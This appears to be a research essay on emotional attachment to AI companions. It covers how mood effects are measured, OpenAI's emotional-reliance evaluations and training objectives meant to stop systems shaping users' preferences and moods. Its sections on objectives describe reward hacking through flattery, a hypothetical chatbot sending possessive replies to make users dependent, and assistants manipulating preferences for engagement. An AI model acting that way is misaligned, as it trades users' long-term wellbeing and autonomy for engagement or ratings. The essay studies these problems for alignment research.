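Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. De Freitas thinks people attach unusually strongly to AI companions because the companions respond personally, at any hour, and with little risk of rejection. Harvard's D3 research institute reports that Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but he worries that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's later decisions.

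A review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes how they held 12 studies of robots and chatbots to strict definitions. In classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone:

- wants to stay close to them;
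- turns to them for comfort when distressed;
- uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world;
- feels distress when separated from them.

Problematic use has its own criteria, such as losing control, neglecting other priorities, or continuing despite harm. Impram and colleagues found that none of the evidence they reviewed showed either true attachment or a distinct addiction. They don't deny that the bonds mean a lot to people, but they place them on a wide spectrum that includes ordinary companionship and reliance on a chatbot for reassurance.

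Studies of people who call themselves addicted seem to contradict this. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which users reported that a chatbot dominated their thoughts or that they had tried to quit and failed. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes 318 posts by teenagers with similar accounts of conflict, withdrawal and relapse. These accounts match several criteria for behavioural addiction and deserve to be taken seriously. But people who post about being unable to quit don't represent users in general, and nobody assessed them clinically. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likewise compares the reactions to Replika's update to withdrawal but doesn't treat them as a diagnosis.

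The review may have missed some studies, because the original records of its database search were lost and the set of studies had to be reconstructed afterwards. It includes only twelve studies, spread over care robots, scripted chatbots and language models. It covers work only up to 2025, before the journal papers on grief and on loneliness over time came out. The grief posts are directly relevant to distress at separation, and the donated Character.AI chats are directly relevant to seeking comfort, but neither study tested whether people use a chatbot as a secure base.

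The review is a good reason to avoid the word "addiction" for most users, but it is weaker evidence that their bonds with chatbots are harmless. Someone could keep full control over their chatbot use, meet none of the criteria for a disorder and still feel slightly lonelier every month. Conversely, a housebound person might be deeply attached to a chatbot and feel better for years because of it.

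## Ways to measure the effect

One day's answers may not distinguish someone who is becoming slightly lonelier every month from someone whom a chatbot is helping, so researchers need repeated reports from the same people. From those reports, they need to estimate the level of each person's mood, how much it varies, how fast it recovers after a disturbance, and how it differs from what it would have been without the system.

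### Two people with the same average mood

Suppose that Ana and Ben, two invented users, rate their mood from 0 to 10 every evening for ten days:

- Ana: 7, 6, 2, 5, 8, 6, 4, 3, 5, 4
- Ben: 7, 8, 6, 5, 4, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6

These are the same ten ratings in a different order. After her worst day, Ana is back at 5 the next evening. Ben slides for four days and then needs three more to get from 2 back to 5. If m(t) is the mood on day t, the measures are:

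| Measure | Formula | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | μ = mean of m(t) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Variability | σ = square root of the mean of (m(t) − μ)² | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Emotional inertia | φ = Σ(m(t) − μ)(m(t−1) − μ) / Σ(m(t) − μ)² | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Days to halve a disturbance | h = ln 0.5 / ln φ | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Induced shift in level | Δ = μ with the system − μ without it | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 6 = −1 |

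Psychologists call day-to-day autocorrelation emotional inertia. It measures how much of today's departure from a person's average carries over to tomorrow. At 0 nothing carries over, and near 1 almost everything does. The halving time assumes that the same fraction φ of any disturbance remains after each day. Ana's halving time of 0.3 days means only "less than a day", because evening ratings don't capture changes between evenings. In the toy model, the inertia from one turn to the next is 1 − A − B + Bg. This is 0.7 for a chatbot that is always neutral and 0.98 for exaggerated mirroring with g = 1.4, which gives the halving times of 2 and 34 turns.

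Ana and Ben would look identical in a study that reported only level and variability. But ten days are too few to be confident about their inertia, because the margin of error on each figure is about half a point either way. A slow drift in level can also look like inertia. If someone's mood falls steadily for three months, neighbouring days will resemble each other even if the person recovers from every bad day by the next morning.

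High inertia is also different from being stuck in a low mood. A person might rate their mood at 3 nearly every day, jump to 7 on their birthday and be back at 3 the next evening. They have low inertia and recover quickly, but they return to a bad mood. A test of settling therefore has to measure the mood people return to as well as how quickly they return to it.

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that Ana would have averaged 5 and Ben 6 without the chatbot. No diary could provide these numbers, so estimating the induced shift requires a comparison group.

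### Scoring moods in simulated conversations

The existing test that comes closest to these measures is ETrajEval, which Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, designed for chatbots that give emotional support. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o plays a user in a distressing situation, such as one who regrets past choices in life.
2. The simulated user and the chatbot talk for about 40 turns. Along the way, the user may learn of one or three upsetting events, such as relatives comparing them with more successful peers. The chatbot has to work out from the user's messages that something has happened.
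3. Another model scores the user's emotion at every turn, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).
4. The team summarises the scores with three formulas.

Baseline Emotional Level is the average score. Emotional Trajectory Volatility compares the user's chances of moving up and down the scale, and doesn't measure variability as its name suggests. It divides the scale into states and estimates the user's chance of moving from each state to every other in a single turn. For each pair of states, it subtracts the chance of moving down from the chance of moving up, giving more weight to large moves and to moves out of the lowest states. Emotional Centroid Position consists of two averages, one of the states before each turn and one of the states after.

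The centroid adds little information. Nearly all the scores appear in both averages, so the difference between the averages is the last score minus the first, divided by the number of turns. Tan and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of consistency, but a calm conversation and a very unstable one get the same value if they begin and end with the same scores.

The volatility measure has a more serious problem, which is easiest to see with only two states, low (0) and high (1). Let p be the chance of moving from low to high in one turn, and q the chance of moving from high to low. Without the weights, the measure is p − q and the inertia is 1 − p − q.

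| Simulated user | p | q | Long-run average | p − q | Inertia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow to change | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cheerful whatever happens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Undefined |

Ana and Ben get the same scores on both of ETrajEval's measures, even though one is flexible and the other slow. A user who cheers up immediately and never feels bad again, even when the upsetting event arrives, would get the best possible score. That permanent good mood is what mathematicians call an absorbing state, the most extreme kind of stable state.

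ETrajEval counts a stable mood as success, provided the mood is pleasant. This is intentional, since Tan and colleagues want chatbots to "improve and stabilize" users' emotions, which is a sensible aim for someone in distress. The test would penalise a companion whose sombre replies kept a user low. But it could reward one whose flattery kept a user content for as long as they kept chatting, because the flattery would also have produced a stable, pleasant mood.

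Among the models tested in English, Kimi K2 had the highest average level (49.0 out of 100) and Mistral 3.2 the lowest (33.9). A role-playing version of ByteDance's Doubao scored 34.9, well below the general-purpose version's 47.2, so a companion-like style did not help. Strategies that redirected the user's attention improved mood fastest. Distraction can interrupt brooding, but it may leave the problem in place for the next evening, and the simulation does not extend that far.

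Every chatbot faced the same scenarios and the same simulator, so differences between their scores are a kind of induced shift, though the shift is in GPT-4o's portrayal of a person. The paper also describes a "causally adjusted" estimate of emotion. The adjustment concerns how one emotional state leads to the next, and it improved the emotion classifier's accuracy by up to 2.7 percentage points. It does not estimate how the user would have felt without a chatbot.

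In *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) try to make the simulated person more realistic. One language model updates the user's thoughts, emotions and goals after each reply, another writes the user's messages, and a third rates the conversation from that user's point of view. To check the ratings, the team had 50 people talk to chatbots and rate the conversations themselves. When given only the text, the best rating model's scores for mood improvement correlated with people's own ratings at 0.43. Adding the user's profile and inner state raised the correlation to 0.61, which still leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained. Conversations last at most 15 turns. Being engaging is one of the ten qualities that raise a chatbot's rating.

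### Grading the chatbot's replies

Companies mostly test what the chatbot writes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing, introduced a test for emotional reliance that uses difficult conversations earlier models had handled badly. A language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules on encouraging unhealthy dependence or attachment. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time, and the October version passed 97.6% of the time.

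That test used fixed conversations. In 2026 OpenAI added "dynamic" ones, in which a simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes and tries to draw it into bad behaviour. The score is the share of all the chatbot's messages that follow the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives these results for August, with the previous default model for comparison:

| Share of messages within the rules | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
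| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

For Sol, only the drop on self-harm was statistically significant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which followed in September, did not differ significantly from these two models.

Scoring each message separately makes failures look rarer than they would seem to a user. If 96.1% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 55% chance of containing at least one bad reply. At 98.9%, the chance would be 20%. In practice, failures probably cluster in a few conversations, and the simulated users are much harder to handle than ordinary ones. OpenAI found no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users, and planned to investigate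 why the two kinds of test disagreed. They could disagree because they sample different conversations. OpenAI has described its offline tests as close to a worst case, often with very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models.

Synthetic prompts can also show an improvement that prompts from real users do not. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) tested a new voice model on emotional reliance with both kinds of prompt. The model scored 0.91 on synthetic prompts, up from 0.72 for the previous voice model. On prompts from real users it scored 0.82, down from 0.88, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI attributes the difference to real conversations being more ambiguous, having longer histories and including users who keep pressing the model.

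None of these tests follows the user after the conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good reply, a user writes that they would rather talk to AI than to people. The chatbot answers warmly that it wants to add to the user's relationships, not replace them, then asks why talking to it feels easier. This reply follows the rules and might lead the user to call a friend, but it also invites another message. Researchers would have to follow the user over the next few weeks to learn which effect was stronger.

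A chatbot could pass every test and still leave its users lonelier. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI became less lonely, even though most of them had used it for work, where its replies would rarely touch on attachment.

### Counting attached users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment. The company looks for patterns such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so 0.15% would now be about 1.35 million people.

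Rare conditions are hard to count. In a hypothetical population of a million users, 1,000 of whom are attached, a classifier that catches 90% of the attached users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 attached users and 999 others. It would estimate the rate at 0.19% instead of 0.1%, and more than half of the flagged users would not be attached. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

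In the Reddit analysis by De Freitas and colleagues, which Boles describes, a third of the posts about ChatGPT were negative after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. This is a share of posts, not users, so it doesn't show that the problem is much bigger than OpenAI's figure suggests. If one in a thousand of the 1.35 million attached users wrote a single angry post, that would be 1,350 posts, enough to change the mood of a forum. OpenAI's figure counts signs of attachment while people have the chatbot, whereas the Reddit figure counts complaints after it has changed, some of which presumably have nothing to do with attachment. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether anyone's mood changed over time.

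In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of them also got help elsewhere (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). In a survey of adults who use generative AI, the share was more than ten times as large (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*).

| Estimate | Share of what | What counts |
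| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15% | ChatGPT's users in a given week | Signs of heightened attachment in conversations |
| 2.7% | Secondary school students in England | Reporting use of chatbots for mental health support |
| Nearly a third | Adults who use generative AI | Reporting use for emotional support, coping advice or similar help |
| 33% | Posts in ChatGPT forums after GPT-5 | A negative post |

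Asking a chatbot for advice on coping with stress is common and may be healthy, so the surveys can't be used to check OpenAI's estimate of attachment.

### Misread, simulated and misreported moods

Automatic classifiers make it easier to track emotion over thousands of conversations, but their errors distort inertia (how much a mood persists) more than averages. The classifier in ETrajEval agreed with human labels about 90% of the time in English and 75% in Chinese. Suppose a person's mood is either good or bad, equally often, and the classifier's mistakes are random. If its accuracy is c, the measured change in average mood is the true change multiplied by 2c − 1, and measured inertia is true inertia multiplied by (2c − 1)². A true inertia of 0.8 would then be measured as 0.51 in English and 0.20 in Chinese. A researcher might wrongly conclude that Chinese speakers recover faster, when the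 difference came from the classifier's lower accuracy in Chinese.

Consistent mistakes by an emotion classifier can make a mood look more persistent than it is. If the classifier regularly takes one person's dry humour for gloom, it will record a long, unbroken low mood. People also assign the emotion labels by reading the dialogue, so even a classifier that matched those labels perfectly would measure how the writer sounds, not necessarily how they feel.

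Simulated users avoid some of these problems because a program can record their emotional state directly. But nothing happens to them between sessions. They don't sleep badly, see a friend or get bored of the chatbot over a month, and they can't become dependent on it because they can't miss it when it is gone. A researcher could simulate a year of evenings, but would have to decide how much of each evening's mood carries over to the next, which is what the study is meant to measure.

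Asking people directly is better, though self-reports drift. After a bad winter, someone may rate a day 5 that they would once have rated 4. They may also answer carelessly by the sixth week, or skip the survey when they feel worst. If Ana and Ben each left out the days they would have rated 3 or lower, both would average 5.6 instead of 5. Random assignment cancels out drift that is the same in every group, but not drift caused by the chatbot, which might, for example, encourage people to describe ordinary tiredness as distress. An interviewer who doesn't know which version a person used could occasionally check that person's ratings.

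### A trial that would test settling

No published trial has combined the pieces needed to test settling, but most of the pieces exist. Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people at random and surveyed them again two weeks after it came back. Kirk and colleagues adjusted one trait of a chatbot by degrees with a steering vector. A new trial could use a similar vector for emotional tone, from sombre to cheerful, and randomly assign people who are new to companion chatbots to one of four groups:

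- **Adaptive:** the chatbot's tone follows the user's own mood.
- **Borrowed:** the tone follows the mood of another participant, in the adaptive group.
- **Steady:** the tone stays the same throughout.
- **Diary only:** the person has no chatbot.

The adaptive and borrowed groups would receive the same tones in the same order, and only the link to the user's own mood would differ. The steady group is necessary because a borrowed tone will sometimes be jarring, as when the system answers bad news cheerfully, and the adaptive version could look good merely by avoiding that. The diary group is used to estimate how people would have felt with no system. Replies to anyone in crisis must follow the same safety rules in every group.

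Everyone would report their mood once a day, to the researchers and not to the chatbot, for three weeks beforehand, twelve weeks of use and six weeks of withdrawal. Twelve weeks of reports would bring the margin of error on one person's inertia down to about 0.2. The analysis would then fit each person's reports in each phase to

m(t) = μ + φ(m(t−1) − μ) + chance

where μ is the level they return to and φ is their inertia. The induced shift is the change in μ from before the trial to the period of use, minus the same change in the diary group.

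Settling also requires a disturbance. Waiting for bad luck would be slow, and causing it would be unethical, but researchers could send each person a pleasant surprise, such as an unexpected bonus payment, on a random day in each phase. The effect on any one person would be small, so the researchers would have to average over many people. These are the patterns that different accounts predict for a chatbot that lowers mood:

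| Account | During use | After a pleasant surprise | After withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Same level as the diary group | Return to the old level | No change |
| People get used to it | Level falls, then recovers | Return to the old level | Little lasting change |
| Steady pull | Level falls and stays down | Return to the lower level | Return to the old level |
| Self-sustaining state | Level falls and stays down | Return to the lower level | Level stays down |

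A steady pull and a self-sustaining state would both count as settling while people use the chatbot, so researchers can tell them apart only during the withdrawal period. If the level fell further in the adaptive group than in either the borrowed or the steady group, adaptation would be the likely cause.

The trial would need about 1,600 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the size of the drop in loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial, or about 800 per group if mood before the trial predicts later mood well. Even then, harm to a small minority might not show in the average. The researchers should therefore also compare how much individual changes vary in each group, and recruit extra people with few friends, since the survey of Character.AI users suggests that they may fare worse.

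Withdrawing the chatbot raises an ethical problem, because some users grieve even when a company only changes a chatbot's personality, as Boles describes. Recruiting new users, announcing the end date at the start and having clinicians monitor the daily reports would reduce the risk. But an announced ending also saddens users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, separation distress rose mostly in the last week. The withdrawal period has to last long enough for this distress to pass, and the main comparison should probably exclude its first two weeks.

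This design tests adaptation within and between conversations but not retraining. To include retraining, researchers would have to split participants into communities, give some communities their own chatbot retrained on their members' reactions, and give the rest a chatbot that never changes. Everyone in a community would share the same model, so a trial with 4,000 people in 20 communities would have only 20 independent observations of the effect of retraining. A company with hundreds of millions of users could include many more communities.

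## Objectives meant to avoid the effect

Even a trial like that would measure only how far a chatbot shifts its users' moods. A developer who wants to train against harmful shifts would still have to decide which shifts are harmful. Therapy chatbots are meant to change how people feel, and in trials they reduce depression. An objective that penalised every emotional change would penalise that improvement too.

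### Which emotional influence is a harm

Suppose someone spends most evenings going over the day's failures, and a chatbot gradually gets them to stop. One way to judge this change is by what the person wanted before they used the chatbot. If they already wanted help with brooding, the chatbot gave them what they wanted and can't have caused that wish. But people sometimes want things that keep them unwell. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a developer who trains a therapy chatbot on the initial preferences of a man called Charlie. Charlie initially approves of some unhealthy ways of thinking, so the chatbot encourages them, even if he would later have doubted them.

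Judging an AI's influence by whether the person endorses it afterwards allows for such changes of mind. Many people are glad they went to therapy sessions they had dreaded. But the influence itself can cause the person to endorse it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it can satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have objected.

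A developer could also set aside what people say they want and measure how they are doing, by tracking their symptoms, sleep and contact with friends. A chatbot can't raise these scores just by changing someone's opinion of it. However, somebody has to choose the measures, and any choice will be wrong for some people. A person who is happy alone would score badly on social contact, and a chatbot that nudged them to socialise to raise the score would be manipulating them, even if the developer meant well.

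*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines socioaffective alignment as fitting an AI system to a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person change each other. The paper calls the opposite social reward hacking, in which a system uses social cues, such as flattery, to shape what people want. This earns the system short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, while harming the user's long-term wellbeing. The paper bases its account of wellbeing on three psychological needs: competence (mastering things), autonomy (making choices that are really one's own) and relatedness (feeling connected to others).

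Needs can conflict, though. A companion chatbot may make a lonely person feel connected but leave them less used to compromising with other people. A chatbot that challenges its users may help them grow but may override their choices, so Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues suggest that it challenge users only if they seek it, and that it rely on sound argument. They identify these trade-offs but don't say how much weight each need should get, and a training objective would require those weights.

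Ifländer and colleagues object that socioaffective alignment is about how systems should relate to users but leaves open which emotional effects are impermissible. One effect they consider harmful is affective self-alienation, in which a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the system's shaping instead of "her own evaluative history". For example, a woman who used to worry whenever a friend was ill might barely react to such news after a year of easy evenings with a chatbot. Nothing would feel wrong to her, because emotions direct attention and she would no longer notice what she had stopped caring about. If a researcher asked whether she endorsed the change, she would probably say yes. Ifländer and colleagues therefore argue that what people report at the time can't be the only test of harm.

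That seems right as a criticism of satisfaction surveys. But therapy also breaks with a person's emotional history. Someone who loses a lifelong fear of dogs no longer responds to them as before. Calling this recovery and the other case alienation requires a view about which responses were worth keeping. Ifländer and colleagues offer no measure of self-alienation, so nobody knows how common it is.

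Influence is easy to judge when all the standards agree. If a person signs up for help with depression, gets better by a clinician's measure and is still glad a year later, hardly anyone would object to the influence. The technical proposals differ mainly in what the system does when the standards conflict.

### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalising a recommender for departing from "safe shifts", which are courses a person's preferences could take without much cause for concern. This avoids having to say which changes are good. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the system recommended items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

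In slightly simplified notation, u(t) is a list of numbers describing the user's preferences at time t, x(t) describes the item the user picks from the recommendations, and their product is how much the user engages with it. The recommender maximises the expected total of

u(t)·x(t) + v₁ u(0)·x(t) + v₂ n(t)·x(t)

Here u(0) is the user's initial preferences, n(t) is what their preferences would have been at time t under random recommendations, and v₁ and v₂ are the weights on these two baselines. To score well on all three terms, an item has to suit the user's current preferences, their initial ones, and the ones they would have had under random recommendations.

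Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a music service plays either cheerful songs (x = −1) or sombre ones (x = 1) to a listener who slightly prefers cheerful ones (u = −0.2). Cheerful songs leave this taste alone, a random mix would move it to −0.1, and months of sombre songs would move it to 0.6. With both weights at 1, each song eventually scores:

| Judged by | Cheerful songs | Sombre songs |
| --- | --- | --- |
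| Current taste | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Initial taste | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Taste after a random mix | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Adding the baselines changes the service's best strategy from making the listener sombre to leaving the listener alone. But if sombre songs could push the listener's taste all the way to 1, their total would be 0.7, and leaving the listener alone would be best only with larger weights.

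A company can't observe its users' preferences, let alone how they would change under a recommender it hasn't released. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore train a model on logs of past recommendations and choices. The model estimates the preferences that best explain a user's next choice, and the company can then use it to simulate users under a new recommender. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to clicks.

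They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect to find most engaging. A recommender that planned ahead, with no penalty, drove these users' preferences into one small region. These are the results for planners trained and scored with the true model of the users:

| Total reward judged by | No penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
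| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total score | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The jump in the total is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained on that total. The separate rows are more informative. Engagement fell by 30%, which few companies would accept lightly, but the recommendations matched the users' original tastes far better.

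In practice, a company would have to train its recommender on an estimated model of its users. When Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did this, the penalised recommender still scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. Under the estimated model, though, the unpenalised recommender scored 7.17, more than twice its true score. The penalised recommender still ranked higher, as it should have, but a company relying on the estimate would have underestimated how badly the unpenalised one was treating its users.

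Nobody has published a test of this penalty on real users. The simulation also used conditions in which manipulation was bound to be worthwhile for a planner. A baseline is harder to choose for moods than for tastes. A feed can show random posts, but random replies from a chatbot would be useless, so a chatbot with a steady tone might be a better baseline. The penalty also discourages recovery, because a system that keeps a depressed user close to their initial state, or to the course they would have followed anyway, scores better than one that helps them out of depression.

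### When the person who judges also changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues set out the general problem as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts step by step: each action brings a reward and changes the state of the world with certain probabilities. The dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- **S**, the possible states of the world;
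- **Θ**, the possible cognitive states of the person, which cover preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- **A**, the actions the system can take;
- **T**, the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the action;
- **R_θ**, the reward for each step, as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it.

Because people in different states can judge the same action differently, "maximise the reward" no longer picks out a single best behaviour. A made-up example, which follows the structure of one in the paper, makes this concrete. Each evening for ten evenings, a companion chatbot sends either an ordinary reply or a possessive one, such as a complaint that the user is going out. A possessive reply leaves the user dependent on the chatbot the next evening, and an ordinary reply leaves them independent. The user judges the replies like this:

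| | Possessive reply | Ordinary reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| While independent | −2 | 1 |
| While dependent | 3 | 0 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts. Treating ordinary replies as the equivalent of doing nothing, these are the chatbot's best strategies under each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | If the user starts independent | If the user starts dependent |
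| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The user on each evening | Possessive | Possessive |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Possessive | Possessive |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Ordinary | Possessive |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have been if the chatbot did nothing | Ordinary | Possessive once, then ordinary |
| Constrained real-time | The user on each evening, but the chatbot may not change their state | Ordinary | Ordinary |
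| Myopic | The user tonight, ignoring later evenings | Ordinary | Possessive |
| Privileged | One state that the designer considers right | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every state the user could be in | Ordinary | Ordinary |

Under real-time reward, the first possessive reply scores three points lower than an ordinary one and each later one scores two points higher, so possessive replies earn a higher total from the third evening on. Under final reward, they score higher even over a single evening, because the user is already dependent when judging it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning roughly follow the real-time objective, and that standard training on people's ratings of chatbot replies resembles the final one.

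An assistant that optimizes initial reward, meaning the preferences a user starts with, helps independent users stay independent but also keeps dependent users dependent. It can also change users so that they no longer hold the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition keeps encouraging him long after he has come to hate writing.

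Optimizing only for the short term helps prevent slow influence, but not replies that please users immediately and do damage later. Optimizing for the long term can also help. Clickbait attracts attention at first but reduces trust later, so a recommender optimized over a long enough period would stop using it.

The last row of the table is the paper's own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if the person, in every state they could reach, would judge it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among such policies, the system uses one that can't be improved for one state without becoming worse for another. The proposal would allow a reply that both the independent and the dependent user preferred to an ordinary one, perhaps an offer to help plan a visit to a friend. But it rules out every possessive reply, because the independent user loses three points each time.

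Objectives that protect one user can keep another from getting treatment, even when the numbers are the same. Suppose the user is afraid to leave the house, and the chatbot can either chat or set exercises that confront the fear. At first the user hates the exercises (−2) and likes chatting (1). Once they are recovering, they value the exercises (3) and would slip back without them. All five objectives that protected the independent user leave this user unable to leave the house, while the two that exploited the independent user lead the chatbot to set the exercises.

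The two stories are mathematically identical, so no objective that uses only these numbers can get both right. The privileged objective can, but only because the designer decides in advance that recovery is good and dependence is bad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that developers must either add value cautiously and risk doing almost nothing, or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

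All eight objectives also require knowledge that no one has. The analysis assumes the designer knows which states a user could be in, how each reply moves the user between states, and how the user would judge every reply from each state. The paper tests the objectives on small worked examples, and none of its comparisons involves real people.

### Ignoring the reward that comes through mood

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove a system's incentive to influence users without deciding which moods are good. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and a system could easily do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A user's mood fits this description. Under their approach, the system gets no credit for any reward that its actions produce by changing the delicate part.

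Let a be a possible reply, d a default reply, and Z the user's mood, which depends on the reply. Ordinary training looks for the reply that maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), the total reward when the mood responds as it really would. The path-specific objective replaces this with

U(a, Z(d))

so that the reply has all its other effects while the mood stays as the default reply would have left it.

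The hypothetical chatbot gains 88 messages a month by making a contented person lonely. The path-specific calculation excludes those extra messages because, with a neutral reply as the default, it treats the person as contented on every later evening. The irritating reply therefore scores −2, for the two messages it loses tonight, and the chatbot gains nothing by sending it.

The chatbot can still respond to moods that it didn't cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river, while a path-specific one takes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific robot takes the short path. A chatbot trained this way could adapt to a user who had become lonely after moving house, without any incentive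 to make users lonely.

The method does not protect against side effects. If a sombre reply makes the user feel understood and send one extra message tonight, it scores +1, even if it also keeps the user low for weeks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is safe only where unintended effects are unlikely to do harm, and suggest that political beliefs might be robust enough. Moods may be less robust, particularly in people with a tipping point between good and bad states. The objective also gives a reply no credit for improving the user's mood, even if it lifts them out of a depression.

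They tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as the delicate part. They tried three ways of estimating what those interests would have been, which were freezing them at their initial values, assuming a simple natural trend, and simulating a random recommender. All three slowed the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Interests still drifted because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, so even a random recommender changed them. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy was to repeatedly move recommenders between groups of users. This slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

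This calculation is difficult with real users. A developer would need to know how many messages people would send after a month of irritating replies if those replies had not affected their mood, and no real person is in that situation. Beyond a single step, the developer can't get the answer from experiments alone and needs a simulator or strong assumptions. They also need a diagram of what causes what and a way to observe mood. Nobody has reported using the method on a deployed product.

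*Agent Incentives* (2021) proposes a simpler, related objective that rewards the system for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions therefore doesn't increase the reward. This may work for tastes that last for years, but moods change within hours. A chatbot that relied on a fixed record of a user's sadness would keep offering comfort after the user had cheered up.

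### Asking users now, or asking them later

Asking people what they want is a far simpler remedy, and researchers have tried it on real users. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, the feed built from stated preferences contained less anger than the one ranked by engagement. This approach requires honest answers but no theory of mood. But most users won't rate everything they see, so a company would have to predict the other ratings from a few answers, and it might lose some engagement. The study also didn't train a recommender on the answers.

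Asking users what they prefer doesn't solve the problem of slow influence, because the system has already changed the person who answers. Asking every evening amounts to real-time reward in the table of objectives, and the dependent user would ask for more possessive replies.

*RLHS* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, describes a method in which evaluators rate a chatbot's advice after reading a simulated account of what happened next, so they don't have to wait for real outcomes. Someone who wants to resign in anger might like a chatbot that encourages them, but an evaluator who has read that they then missed three months' rent would probably rate the advice lower. The paper tests the method on three tasks in which the chatbot acts as a consultant. In simulations and in experiments with people, the method left users significantly better off than training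 on immediate ratings did, and users remained highly satisfied.

Hindsight has an advantage over final reward. The evaluator reads about the consequences but hasn't spent three months with the chatbot, so the chatbot can't have won them over in that time. The weakness of hindsight is that it relies on a simulated future. Rent is fairly predictable, but a simulator of emotional effects would have to predict what months of sombre replies do to a person, which no trial has measured. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may be inadequate when events unfold over many stages. Its experiments concerned advice, not companionship or mood.

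### Suggesting breaks

A system can also simply interrupt itself. Many platforms let users schedule reminders to take a break, and Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, train a recommender to choose the moment. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. In this case the user's visits are the predator, and their interest is the prey that the visits use up:

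dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here λ is how often the user visits, z is their interest (from 0 to 1), and p is the share of visits when the system suggests a break instead of content. The habit of visiting fades at rate α without good content, and content strengthens it at rate β. Interest recovers at rate γ and runs down at rate δ.

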